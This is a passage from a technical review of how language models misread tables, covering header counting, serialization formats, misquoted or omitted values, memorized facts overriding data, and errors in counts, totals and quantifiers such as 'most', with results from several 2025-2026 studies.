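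Many of the other errors come from how the model counts the header. Under the prompt's rules, counting starts at 0 and the top-left position is 0|0. The top-left cell of the sales table is the heading "Region", so a model could reasonably count the header as row 0, the North as row 1 and the South as row 2. The answer key leaves out the header, so the North is row 0 and the South is row 1. A model that counts the header will therefore answer "North" for row 1 when the key has "South", and it will give 893 a row number one higher than the key does.

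GPT-5.2's answers fit this explanation. When it had to give the position of a value in an image, only about 3 percent of its answers had both the row and the column right. When the row and column numbers were scored separately, about 45 percent were right. Roughly 84 percent of its answers therefore had exactly one of the two numbers right, as we would expect if it usually gave the right column and a row number that was off by one. Ahsan and colleagues also ran the image tests without the instructions on how to count. GPT-5.2's score for reading the cell at a given position then rose by 52.7 points, which suggests that the instructions had caused many of the errors.

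Header counting probably also explains part of the gap between formats. HTML has a special tag for heading cells, Markdown puts a line of dashes below the header, and in LaTeX the header can look like any other row. The clearer the header, the easier it is for a model to leave it out of the count. The very low scores for LaTeX are therefore poor evidence that GPT-5.2 couldn't find a row. But whether the header counts still matters to anyone who asks a model about "row 12", since spreadsheets count the header and many programs don't.

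### Format matters less in ordinary questions

The same study included 700 ordinary questions, which mostly refer to cells by name or description. On these questions, the strongest models did nearly equally well in every format. When the tables were given as text, GPT-5.2 answered 57.3 to 58.0 percent correctly across the three formats, and Gemini 3 Flash 65.0 to 65.7 percent. A smaller model, Qwen3 30B, ranged from 46.6 percent with Markdown to 51.1 percent with HTML.

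The absolute scores in TABVERSE depend partly on how its questions were chosen and scored. Ahsan and colleagues wanted equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and they used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to sort them. Each model answered every question from three images, and a question counted as hard if at most three of the six answers were right. The two models' average was therefore between 0 and 50 percent on the hard half and between 67 and 100 percent on the easy half. Their overall average on those images had to fall between 33 and 75 percent, however well they read tables in general. The scoring also rejected correct answers with extra words around them. When Ahsan and colleagues accepted such answers, GPT-5.2's score on HTML text rose from 57.4 to 66.0 percent. These choices affect comparisons between formats less, because each model answered the same questions in every format.

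Other studies also find modest differences between text formats. In Wang and colleagues' tests, HTML and Markdown scores were usually within two points of each other, which is within the margin of error. In *TeleTables* (2026), a test on tables from telecommunications, most models did best with HTML, but Markdown came close with 42 percent fewer tokens. Accuracy was lower with images. Qwen2.5-VL 72B answered 77.2 percent of questions correctly from images and 85.6 percent from HTML. The size of this drop depends on the model, though. In TABVERSE, Gemma 3 12B scored about 10 points higher with text than with images, while Gemini 3 Flash did equally well with both.

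The best evidence on newer models comes from *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), which tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on questions about US Treasury publications, with the tables in either HTML or Markdown. The tables have several levels of headings. For the Markdown version, the researchers joined these into one long heading, such as "Sept 30, 1990 > Currency > Total", to keep information that Markdown would otherwise lose. Seven models did better with HTML, three did better with Markdown, and one did equally well with both. Most of the gaps were three questions or fewer. The largest was for Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 55.6 percent correctly with Markdown and 46.6 percent with HTML.

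The small difference in these models' final scores suggests that the gaps of 35 to 59 points in the experiment with tall and wide tables won't carry over to current models in ordinary use. It does not show that the models read cells equally well from both formats, because they worked as agents that could search files and run code. The three models tested on tall and wide tables had fewer than four billion parameters and were instructed to return only the value. A model that can reason before answering can write out "Region is South, 2024 is 950, 2025 is 893", which puts each label next to its value. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning first raised accuracy in every model they compared, from 62.2 to 67.2 percent for Qwen2.5 7B with Markdown tables.

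The kind of error is more likely to carry over to current models than its frequency. A wide table written row by row still puts headings far from their values, so a current model that makes a mistake there is more likely to pick the wrong column than the wrong row. Putting labels next to values is a simple precaution, but it won't help when the labels are easy to confuse. When three people answered 30 questions about the Treasury publications, their most common mistake was choosing a figure with a similar name, such as total "Public Debt Securities" instead of "Total interest-bearing Public Debt".

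## Misquoted, omitted and invented values

A model can understand a table's layout and still copy a value wrongly or skip a row. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call these data referencing errors. They measured how often such errors occurred in nine open models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters, and distinguish two types.

An incorrect citation is a value that does not match the table, including one that appears nowhere in it. In one example, a model gave "Nikkan Sports Grand Prix (Fall)" as the name of an award, but that was the entry in the "Organization" column. The "Award" column had "Best Supporting Actress". Omitted information is an item missing from a list that should be complete, as when a model listed every row of a table except "Oct 23".

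Yang and colleagues do not count calculation errors, such as copying all four regional figures correctly from the sales table but adding them up incorrectly.

### Errors behind right and wrong answers

The models usually wrote out some reasoning before the final answer, and an error anywhere in this response counted. Yang and colleagues calculated three percentages:

- Error rate = responses with an error / all responses
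- Share of wrong answers with an error = wrong answers with an error in the response / all wrong answers
- Share of faulty responses with a right answer = right answers with an error in the response / all responses with an error

One of their test sets was WikiTableQuestions, which has 4,344 test questions about Wikipedia tables. The published percentages imply these counts for Qwen3 8B:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
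|---|---|---|---|
| Response has an error | 286 | 324 | 610 |
| Response has no error | 3,065 | 669 | 3,734 |
| Total | 3,351 | 993 | 4,344 |

Of 4,344 responses, 610 (14.0 percent) contained an error. Errors appeared in 324 of the 993 responses with wrong answers (32.6 percent), and 286 of the 610 responses with errors (46.9 percent) still gave the right answer.

Yang and colleagues had tens of thousands of long responses, too many to read by hand, so they used a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to judge them. They split each response wherever the tested model had written "Wait", a sign that it was reconsidering, and had Claude check one segment at a time. They also gave Claude the correct answer, because it was easily misled without it. For example, one response said the Soviet Union had won 7 silver medals, when the table listed 7 gold and 3 silver. Claude accepted this error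 when it didn't have the correct answer, but found it by rechecking the table when it did.

Claude, as the judge, may have missed more errors in responses with right final answers, because a wrong answer alerts it to a possible error. If so, the true number is higher than 286. Three annotators reviewed 100 of Claude's judgements and agreed with 92.7 percent on average. A judge that is wrong about 7 percent of the time can still distinguish a model with a 14 percent error rate from one with 46 percent, but its estimates of very low rates are uncertain.

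These are the results for all nine models on WikiTableQuestions:

| Model | Right answers | Error rate | Wrong answers with an error | Faulty responses with a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 57.8% | 35.5% | 56.4% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 16.2% | 35.5% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 77.1% | 14.0% | 32.6% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.3% | 17.6% | 23.6% | 23.9% |
| Table-R1-Zero 7B | 76.1% | 19.3% | 52.4% | 35.1% |
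| Distill-Qwen 7B | 49.5% | 46.0% | 66.6% | 26.9% |
| Distill-Llama 8B | 59.8% | 38.0% | 60.5% | 36.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55.7% | 46.5% | 72.8% | 30.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.4% | 5.7% | 16.3% | 38.3% |

Larger models made fewer errors within the Qwen3 family, but size is a poor predictor of error rates across families. Llama 4 Scout, which ran in a compressed version, made errors nearly three times as often as the much smaller Qwen3 4B.

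Accuracy is not a reliable guide either. Table-R1-Zero 7B, a version of Qwen2.5 7B with extra training on table questions, is 33 points more accurate than the original but has a slightly higher error rate, possibly because a model that reasons at greater length quotes more values and so has more chances to make mistakes.

Telling Qwen3 8B not to omit, misquote or make up anything lowered its error rate only from 14.0 to 12.5 percent, and accuracy barely changed. The table's format had a modest effect, with error rates of 14.0 percent for JSON, 14.3 percent for Markdown and 17.5 percent for CSV.

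Error rates depended more on the task. On FinQA, which asks for calculations from financial reports, 33.6 percent of Qwen3 8B's responses contained an error. The rate was 14.1 percent on SciTab, which asks whether claims about scientific tables are true, and 10.6 percent on TableBench, a mix of fact-checking and numerical questions. The model also made errors when describing tables rather than answering questions, in at least 14 percent of its descriptions of tables from ToTTo, a data-to-text test set. The strongest models of late 2026 probably have lower error rates, but none of them was among the nine tested.

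### How a wrong value can lead to a right answer

Nearly half of Qwen3 8B's faulty responses ended with the right answer, because many answers don't depend on every value the model quotes. Asked which region had the most revenue in 2025, a model could misquote the South's 893 as 950 and still correctly answer "East". In one SciTab case, Qwen3 8B had to check whether one method scored higher than the others, and it misquoted a competitor's 0.714 as 0.704. The method had scored 0.763, so the error didn't change the result.

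On SciTab, 65.6 percent of the faulty responses had the right answer, partly because every answer is true or false and a model can get it right by luck. Some models also corrected an early error later in the response, but the judge checked each segment separately and still counted the error.

Data referencing errors still make answers less accurate. On WikiTableQuestions, Qwen3 8B answered correctly in 82 percent of responses without such an error and 47 percent of those with one. Part of this gap may arise because hard tables cause both misquotes and other mistakes. Two thirds of the wrong answers had no data referencing error, so the model must have made some other mistake, such as miscalculating or misunderstanding the question.

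A test that scores only final answers gives an incomplete picture of how well a model reads tables. It would give full marks to all 3,351 of Qwen3 8B's right answers, although 286 of them (8.5 percent) came with a misquoted or missing value. That is fair if users see only the final answer, but too generous if they also read the reasoning. In a written description, readers see every misquoted value.

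### Checking again and repeating the slip

Reasoning models often recheck their work, but this doesn't reliably catch errors. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which Qwen3 8B had to count the first places in a table of 20 cycling results. It went through the rows one by one but listed only 19, including six first places where the table has seven consecutive ones. The model then checked its count three more times, twice numbering the rows from 0 instead of 1, and made the same omission each time. It answered 16, but the correct number is 17.

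Yang and colleagues suggest that after a first error, a model relies more on its own text than on the table. A list that the model has just written is easier to copy than a table with eight columns, so when the model checks a value again, it may only repeat what it wrote before. In preliminary experiments, they increased the model's attention to the whole table just before it cited a value, and it made fewer errors afterwards. They did not test this on a larger scale.

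### Filtering and resampling

If errors cause wrong answers, removing them should raise accuracy. To test this, Yang and colleagues had three models answer each question eight times. They used Claude as a critic to find data referencing errors, and kept the responses with the fewest. The table gives accuracy on the WikiTableQuestions items for which a model wrote at least one response with an error and at least one without. Majority voting means choosing the most common final answer.

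| Model | All eight responses, average | After filtering, average | Majority vote | Filtering, then majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 64.6% | 70.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% |
| Distill-Qwen 7B | 49.5% | 61.8% | 62.1% | 65.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.0% | 69.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |

Filtering before the vote improved on voting alone by roughly 3 to 9 points. On FinQA, the gain was only 1 to 2 points, perhaps because calculation mistakes are more likely on those questions.

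Qwen3 8B gave some responses with errors and some without on 35 percent of questions. If every question had carried the same 14 percent risk of error, this would have happened on about 70 percent of them. The errors are therefore concentrated in certain questions, but on many of these the model read the table correctly on another try.

The gains shown in the table are probably too high, because the critic knew the correct answers. Yang and colleagues told it to judge only how the input table was used, but it still checks more closely when the final answer is wrong, so filtering out the errors it finds also filters out wrong answers. They describe this critic as an approximate upper limit.

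For a more realistic test, Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to find errors without access to the answer. On 3,600 response segments, half of them faulty, training raised its F1 score from 69.5 to 78.2. F1 combines the share of flagged segments that are faulty with the share of faulty segments that are flagged. Flagging every segment would have scored 66.7, so the untrained model was hardly better. They also trained a version on artificial errors, such as swapped rows and deleted entries. That version got worse at finding errors on FinQA and in Llama 4 Scout's responses, which suggests that real errors are more varied than artificial ones.

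They then used the small critic for resampling. Whenever the critic found an error in a segment, the model wrote that segment again, up to eight tries, before continuing. This keeps later reasoning from building on the error. Qwen3 8B's error rate on WikiTableQuestions fell from 14.0 to 10.1 percent, and its accuracy rose from 77.1 to 78.3 percent. Distill-Qwen 7B gained more on TableBench, where its error rate fell from 46.9 to 32.5 percent and its accuracy rose from 54.8 to 61.7 percent. With the critic that knew the answers, its accuracy had risen to 66.7 percent.

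Qwen3 8B's small gain of 1.1 percentage points is close to the gain expected from the earlier counts. Responses without an error were right 35 points more often than responses with one, so removing the errors from 4 percent of responses should add about 1.4 points. Resampling therefore improves the reliability of the quoted values more than it improves the final answers.

### Values from memory

Some wrong values come from a model's training rather than from the table. Language models learn many facts about well-known people and places, and a model may write a memorized fact instead of the value in the data. This is hard to detect when the data are accurate. If a record gives Barack Obama's year of birth as 1961, a model will write 1961 whether it uses the record or its training.

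Axelsson and Skantze (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, separated reading from recall by writing each input in three versions. The GEM 2024 shared task, a competition for data-to-text systems, adopted their design. Its organisers illustrate the versions with these records:

| Version | Record | What a model might remember |
|---|---|---|
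| Factual | Barack Obama, birth year, 1961 | The same year |
| Counterfactual | Lady Gaga, birth year, 1961 | A different year, 1986 |
| Fictional | Wonyer Lator, birth year, 4397 | Nothing |

A system that only reads its input should do equally well on the factual, fictional and counterfactual versions. It should do better on factual than on fictional inputs if memory helps, and worst on counterfactual inputs if memory interferes. Because the versions have the same structure, this comparison avoids a problem in FreshTab's comparison of old and new tables, where the models also wrote simpler statements about the new tables.

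Axelsson and Skantze applied the design to GPT-3.5, using 70 inputs, each with seven facts about people in the Wikidata database. Crowdworkers hardly agreed on which facts the texts expressed, so the researchers annotated the texts themselves.

| Version | Facts expressed | Facts missing | Facts contradicted | Texts with added information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 471 of 490 | 2 | 17 | 12 of 70 |
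| Counterfactual | 470 of 490 | 8 | 12 | 10 of 70 |
| Fictional | 468 of 490 | 13 | 9 | 9 of 70 |

Contradictions were most common in the factual version. If GPT-3.5 had often replaced the data with memorized facts, they should have been most common in the counterfactual version. This is only weak evidence against interference, because the people were a random sample and GPT-3.5 may have memorized nothing about many of them. The additions seem to come more from writing habits than from memorized facts about a particular person. For example, some texts in all three versions claimed without any basis that the subject was "survived by" a spouse, child or parent, a phrase typical of obituaries.

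The competition offers a larger comparison. Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, report human ratings of texts about inputs of two to seven facts. The inputs came from two sources, with 180 per source and version. At least two crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 7 on whether it contained all the information in the input (no omissions) and only that information (no additions). Their instructions told them to compare the text with the input and ignore whether it was true of the world. These are the average scores for English, where a higher score means fewer problems:

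| System | Language model | No additions: factual | Counterfactual | Fictional | No omissions: factual | Counterfactual | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | Mixtral 8x7B | 5.88 | 5.33 | 5.76 | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.95 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | Mistral 7B | 5.82 | 5.54 | 5.43 | 5.63 | 5.58 | 5.55 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | Mistral 7B | 5.52 | 5.09 | 5.32 | 5.48 | 5.33 | 5.48 |
| OSU-CompLing | Llama 2 7B | 4.91 | 4.49 | 4.28 | 4.99 | 4.74 | 4.47 |
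| DCU-NLG-Small | T5 0.2B | 4.63 | 4.06 | 4.24 | 4.66 | 4.36 | 4.38 |
| RDFpyrealb | None (rules only) | 5.27 | 5.19 | 5.25 | 5.60 | 5.57 | 5.54 |

The five systems with a language model scored an average of 0.45 points lower for additions and 0.20 lower for omissions on counterfactual inputs than on factual ones. The raters may have marked down some texts because the facts were absurd, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because RDFpyrealb, which has no stored knowledge of the world, expressed the same facts and lost only 0.08 and 0.03 points.

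SaarLST's scores best fit the explanation that memorized facts interfere with the output. They fell on counterfactual inputs and almost recovered on fictional ones, for which the model had no memorized facts. A system that used GPT-4 entered only half of the competition, but its scores for additions followed the same pattern, with 5.82 on factual inputs, 5.29 on counterfactual ones and 5.73 on fictional ones. These two systems used the largest language models in the competition. Larger models usually store more facts that can conflict with the data, though two systems are too few to establish a trend.

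OSU-CompLing did worst on fictional inputs in English, which suggests trouble with unfamiliar names. But in Spanish it did slightly better on fictional than on factual inputs. All three systems that wrote in Spanish got their lowest score for additions on counterfactual inputs.

When a model replaces a value with a memorized one, it omits the original and adds another, so replacement should lower the scores for both omissions and additions. The scores for additions fell about twice as much, which suggests that the models also added details without replacing anything. The ratings can't confirm this because raters did not mark which words were wrong.

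The scores also don't measure how many errors a text contained. On one of the two factual sets, human-written texts scored only 5.05 for additions and 5.14 for omissions, lower than most of the systems. Fluency also fell on counterfactual inputs, and Sedoc and colleagues think that clumsy writing lowers the marks raters give for content. The inputs and human texts in that factual set had been public for years, so remembering the wording of a description, as well as the facts, could have helped a model.

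*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) extends the approach to relational databases, which store data in several linked tables. It changes the values but keeps the links, then tests whether a model follows the changed data when it looks up a value, combines tables, calculates a total, compares entries or reasons about time. In these tasks, a remembered value could distort a result without appearing in the answer.

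## Counts, totals and words such as "most"

An aggregate depends on several cells at once, so a model can read nearly all of them correctly and still report a wrong number.

### From rows to a sentence

To report an aggregate, a model has to select the relevant records, include each exactly once, do the right calculation and choose words that fit the result. It can make a mistake at each step, as these sentences about the sales table show.

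| Step | Faulty sentence | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Select the records | The growing regions brought in €5,332,000 in 2025. | This includes the South, which shrank; the other three brought in €4,439,000 |
| Include each one once | The growing regions brought in €3,768,000 in 2025. | The West is missing |
| Calculate | Revenue across the four regions rose by 4.0 percent. | 4.0 is the average of the regional growth rates; the total rose by 3.3 percent |
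| Choose the words | Most of the revenue in 2025 came from the East. | The East had the largest share, but only 46 percent |

The 4.0 percent is easy to miss because the arithmetic is flawless. The regions grew by 10, −6, 2 and 10 percent, and the average of these rates is exactly 4.0. But a simple average gives every region the same weight, although the East had 47 percent of revenue in 2024 and the West only 12 percent. Weighting each rate by the region's 2024 revenue gives the growth of the total:

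(1,200 × 10% − 950 × 6% + 2,400 × 2% + 610 × 10%) / 5,160 = 172 / 5,160 = 3.3%

Counting a record twice is as harmful as leaving one out. If the sales table ended with a row of totals, a model that added up the whole 2025 column would report €10,664,000, twice the true figure.

### How small errors build up

If errors are independent, the formula pⁿ for the chance of an error-free text also gives the chance that a model handles all n rows behind a count correctly, and n can be much larger here. At 99 percent accuracy per row, a model counting over 100 rows gets all 100 rows right about 37 percent of the time.

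| Each row is right | 15 rows | 100 rows | 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 86.0% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% of the time | 98.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% of the time | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

Errors in a count can cancel out. If a model skips 0.5 percent of rows on average and counts another 0.5 percent twice, its count of 100 rows will be right about 46 percent of the time, even though it will make no errors only 37 percent of the time. Errors rarely cancel in a sum, because the skipped value and the repeated one are usually different. If 70 of 100 rows have a property, the model can miss 19 of the 70 and still correctly say that most rows have it. But if it says that all rows have a property, overlooking a single exception makes the statement false.

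Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, use the same formula to explain why reasoning models count less accurately in longer texts. They scattered up to 20 short records through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models from five families how many there were. Without reasoning, median accuracy in the shortest passages was 100 percent for 3 records, 30 percent for 10 and zero for 20. This fall is steeper than independent errors would produce, since 30 percent for 10 records would then imply 70 percent for 3 and 9 percent for 20.

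Shan and colleagues argue that a model that answers immediately attends to all the records at once, and neighbouring counts become harder to tell apart as the number grows. A model that reasons first lists the records one by one, which is closer to the situation the formula describes. Reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 points, depending on the model.

Listing works because the records differ. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, had 205 models count identical items, such as a row of the letter "a" separated by commas. They measured the longest sequence each model could count exactly more than half the time. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5, a leading model of 2026, reached 317. Reasoning did not change the median, probably because a model can't note which of many identical items it has already counted.

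Accuracy in this test also fell abruptly, typically from above 80 percent to below 20 percent over a range one tenth the size of the limit. If errors were independent, the same fall would take a range twice the size of the limit. The compounding formula therefore poorly describes how models count identical items. Table rows usually have names or other distinguishing values, so these limits don't carry over directly to tables.

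Current models can count short lists. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion or more parameters were almost always right on lists of up to 20 items. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), the older Qwen 2.5 32B tended to answer 12 for a list of 11 common words and 14 for a list of 15. The researchers could usually read the correct count from the model's internal activity, so part of the problem was turning that count into an answer.

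### Longer tables and harder operations

*TABLEROUTE* (Wang, Gan and Qi, 2026) measured how table length affects different kinds of question. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B read whole tables and answered questions about them. The researchers classified each question by the most demanding operation it required. Short tables had up to 2,048 tokens and long ones had more than 6,144.

| Operation | Short tables | Long tables | Drop in points |
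|---|---|---|---|
| Find the row before or after another | 76.3% | 69.1% | 7.2 |
| Read values from a column | 78.5% | 68.7% | 9.8 |
| Sort rows | 78.1% | 64.8% | 13.3 |
| Filter rows by a condition | 77.9% | 61.0% | 16.9 |
| Take the first few rows of a ranking | 79.3% | 61.2% | 18.1 |
| Count, add up or average | 74.7% | 44.9% | 29.8 |
| Calculate a difference, ratio or similar | 88.9% | 52.6% | 36.3 |

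On short tables, aggregates were only slightly harder than lookups, but on long tables the models got more than half of the aggregates wrong. We would expect this pattern if errors compound across rows, because a lookup needs one row however long the table is, while a count may need many more. The results don't prove this, because the researchers compared different tables, and questions about long tables may be harder in other ways. The figures for differences and ratios come from only 102 examples. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones should do better on tables of this length.

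The researchers also examined 200 wrong answers for each table size, covering all kinds of question. With short tables, 44 percent of the errors came from misunderstanding which column, value, condition or operation the question meant, 24 percent from miscounting or other calculation errors, and 17 percent from overlooking relevant cells. With long tables, the shares were 31, 28 and 26 percent. The answers for the two sizes came from different methods, which may explain part of this shift.

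TABLEROUTE uses a table's length and the required operation to decide whether a model should read the whole table, read a reduced version or write a program. It can also add computed results to the prompt. Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, it raised accuracy from 65.0 to 68.9 percent on 103 questions about differences, but only from 73.7 to 74.8 percent on 1,704 counting questions. Wang, Gan and Qi suggest that finding and filtering the right rows remains difficult, and a program that counts correctly can still give a wrong answer if it selects the wrong rows.

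In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, Roig (2025) tested 33 models on synthetic business documents such as leases. The models found questions much harder when they had to combine information from several documents than when the question was about only one.

### Counting when the right rows are in view

A prompt may hold only part of a long table. Bolourani, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TableRouter*, give the example of a table with 48,213 car listings, of which 1,284 are Toyotas made after 2015. A prompt of 2,000 tokens holds only a fraction of these, so an average price calculated correctly from the rows in the prompt may still be wrong for the full table. Their system, which is unrelated to TABLEROUTE, calculates such figures from the full table and puts them in the prompt.

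Bolourani and colleagues selected 45 questions, 41 about counts and four about sums, to test how well models use the relevant rows separately from how well they find them. They gave three models the rows that determine each answer, first alone and then with computed statistics.

| Model | Right answers with rows alone | Right answers with rows and statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18 of 45 (40.0%) | 36 of 45 (80.0%) |
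| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 of 45 (37.8%) | 32 of 45 (71.1%) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39 of 45 (86.7%) | 42 of 45 (93.3%) |

The added statistics may have included the answer, so the gains mainly show that copying a number is easier than calculating it. The results with rows alone are more informative. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 failed on most questions even though they had every row they needed. The newer Qwen3.5 made far fewer mistakes at a similar size, and its gain of three questions from the added statistics could be chance.

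The log of an AI agent resembles a table with one row per step, and users may ask how often the agent did something. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute*, grouped such questions by how many events the answer had to combine. Given extracts of the original log, Qwen3 32B correctly answered 77.1 percent of questions whose answers combined one to five events and 10.0 percent of those whose answers combined more than a hundred. The last group contained only 40 questions, and the event counts are estimates because they come from queries written by a model, which can be wrong.

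In a more controlled test, the model had to count the events in each of 20 logs, with the whole log visible. Accuracy fell from 100 to 80 percent as the average number of events rose from 14 to 53. If errors were independent, 80 percent accuracy at 53 events would mean 99.6 percent accuracy per event. At that rate, accuracy would still be 66 percent at 100 events, so compounding errors can't explain a fall to 10 percent.

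The hardest questions were probably difficult for other reasons too. Some logs were too long to show in full, and some questions asked for several counts at once. In one log of 150 steps, the model had to count eight types of action and got five wrong. Yang, Xue and colleagues then had the model specify what to count and left the counting to a program. The largest group of remaining errors came from faulty specifications, such as a search for "drawer 1" that also matched "drawer 10".

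Counting is even harder when a model has to keep many separate tallies. Upadhyay, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Moneyball with LLMs*, studied this in reverse, from text to table. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B read live commentary on cricket and basketball matches and filled in tables of player statistics. A basketball game has about 24 players, with ten statistics for each. Common errors included crediting an event to the wrong player and counting too many or too few events.

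When the models handled one player at a time, the share of correct cells rose by an average of 15.1 percentage points. In basketball, GPT-4.1 improved from 47 to 67 percent. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is interference between players, not arithmetic. But accuracy rose more, by 20.6 percentage points, when the models only extracted events and a program did the adding, which suggests that arithmetic mattered too. The basketball results understate what the models can do, because the commentary doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct every statistic.

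The cricket results show that a model can appear to count when it is only copying. The commentary often states a batsman's final score when he is out. GPT-4.1 got 89 percent of the cells in the batsmen's tables right with these scores in the commentary and only 61 percent without them. A model could similarly copy from a table's row of totals instead of calculating them.

### What "all", "some", "no" and "most" require

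Words such as "all" and "most" express an aggregate without giving a number. In logic, they describe a relation between two sets. R is the set of things the sentence is about, and S is the set of things that have the stated property. R ∩ S is the set of things in both. In the examples below, R is the four regions in the sales table and S is the regions whose revenue grew.

| Statement | Condition | Result for the sales table |
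|---|---|---|
| All regions grew | Every member of R is in S (R ⊆ S) | False, because of the South |
| Some regions grew | R ∩ S is not empty | True |
| No region grew | R ∩ S is empty | False |
| Most regions grew | R ∩ S contains more than half of R | True, because three of four grew |

Checking a statement that uses a word such as "most", "some" or "all" means selecting two sets of rows and comparing them, so a model can make all the mistakes it makes with counts. Even a true statement can mislead readers. "Some regions grew" would still be true if all four had grown, but most readers would take it to mean that at least one had not. "All regions with revenue above €5 million shrank" is true because no region had revenue that high, so there are no exceptions.

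"Most" is especially prone to misunderstanding. According to *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), people most typically use it for proportions of 91 to 100 percent, while models that answer without reasoning typically use it for 51 to 60 percent. If a model writes that most customers renewed their contracts when 55 percent did, the sentence is, in Reiter's terms, literally true but misleading, because many readers will picture a much larger share.

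Researchers use the term logical table-to-text generation for writing statements that require counting, comparing or similar operations. In FreshTab, Onderková and colleagues scored such statements with TAPEX, a neural network trained to judge whether a statement follows from a table. These are the ranges across five models for tables from early 2025:

| Operation in the statement | Statements that TAPEX accepted |
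|---|---|
| Total, average or similar | 83–94% |
| Count | 79–89% |
| "All" | 44–75% |
| Negation | 54–66% |

The high scores for totals and averages are compatible with the poor results on long tables in TABLEROUTE, because models in FreshTab could choose easy cases, whereas the questions in TABLEROUTE determined what a model had to calculate. The low scores for "all" and negation are harder to interpret, because TAPEX itself can misread a table or a negation.

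### STAT-TO-TEXT and its programs

A program can apply the set definitions exactly, so there is no need for a second neural network to read the table. Eida and colleagues did this in STAT-TO-TEXT, the experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B's statements were 100 percent grounded but only 48.7 percent accurate.

GPT-5.5 generated the 100 tables, each with 15 rows and 5 to 10 columns, on subjects such as health care, retail and farming. The prompt for the 20 statements asked for a mix of statements using "all", "at least one", "most", "no" and "if". Each model wrote a Python program with one test for each statement. While writing it, the model saw its statements and the column headings but not the values, so that it had to write general tests instead of fitting them to the data.

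Given a table of 15 patients, GPT-OSS 120B wrote that most of those older than 60 had cholesterol above 200. The program correctly rejected this statement, because only three of the six patients older than 60, exactly half, had cholesterol that high. It accepted 18 of the model's 20 statements about the table, but three of those 18 used "all" or "no" for a group with only one member. One was "No hypertension patient is a smoker", when the table had only one patient with hypertension. Such statements count as accurate, but they suggest a pattern that the data can't support.

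Human annotators checked the statements for 30 tables per model, 2,400 statements in total.

| Model | Tables scored | Accurate according to the program, all scored tables | Accurate according to people, 30 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 48.7% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94 | 71.3% | 75.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78 | 87.3% | 92.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 95 | 93.8% | 96.5% |

Because each model wrote both the statements and the tests, a misreading could affect both. If a model misread "over 60" as including people aged exactly 60, it might write a false statement and then a test that accepts it. The test would still catch a simple miscount, because the computer does the counting.

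We can estimate how often the tests let false statements through. The programs agreed with the annotators on 91.2 percent of statements overall, and the percentages for each model allow us to work out the two kinds of disagreement:

| Model | True statements that the program rejected | False statements that the program accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 of 338 (27%) | 32 of 262 (12%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46 of 452 (10%) | 4 of 148 (3%) |
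| GPT-OSS 20B | 22 of 554 (4%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 14 of 579 (2%) | 1 of 21 (5%) |

Shared misreadings can explain at most the 39 false statements that the programs accepted, and some of those were probably accepted because of ordinary programming errors. Rejecting true statements was a bigger problem, particularly for Llama 3.1 8B. One of its tests treated "most" as "all" and rejected the statement that most employees had a performance rating of at least 4.0, because one employee had 3.8. Another rejected the statement that every player was a guard, a center or a forward, although all 15 players were.

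A weak model therefore loses points both for false statements and for bad tests. On the tables that people checked, GPT-OSS 120B was 48 points ahead of Llama 3.1 8B according to the programs, but only 40 according to the annotators. The ranking of the four models was the same either way. Having one strong model write the tests for all four models would make the scores easier to compare.

The accuracy scores are also uncertain because they exclude every table for which a model failed to write statements or a working program. For GPT-OSS 20B, 22 of the 100 tables were excluded, nine because it wrote no statements and 13 at the testing stage. Assuming the same number of statements for every table, its accuracy over all 100 would be 68 percent if every missing statement were false and 90 percent if every one were true. For Llama 3.1 70B, which had six tables excluded, the range is 67 to 73 percent.

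The ranges overlap, so the programs' scores alone don't prove that GPT-OSS 20B is more accurate than Llama 3.1 70B over the full set. It probably is more accurate, because nearly all of its missing statements would have to be false for the order to change. GPT-OSS 120B lost only five tables, and its range of 89 to 94 percent is well above either Llama model's.

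## Units, scales, signs and time periods

A model can copy a figure digit for digit and still get it wrong, because a cell rarely contains everything needed to interpret the figure. For example, the cell for the North in 2025 may contain only "1,320", while the year is in the column heading and the words "in thousands of euros" come before the table. In company accounts, brackets around a number often mean that it is negative, and a footnote may say that the financial year ends in June. After serialization, these details can be far from the cells they apply to.

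### Three cases from the sales table

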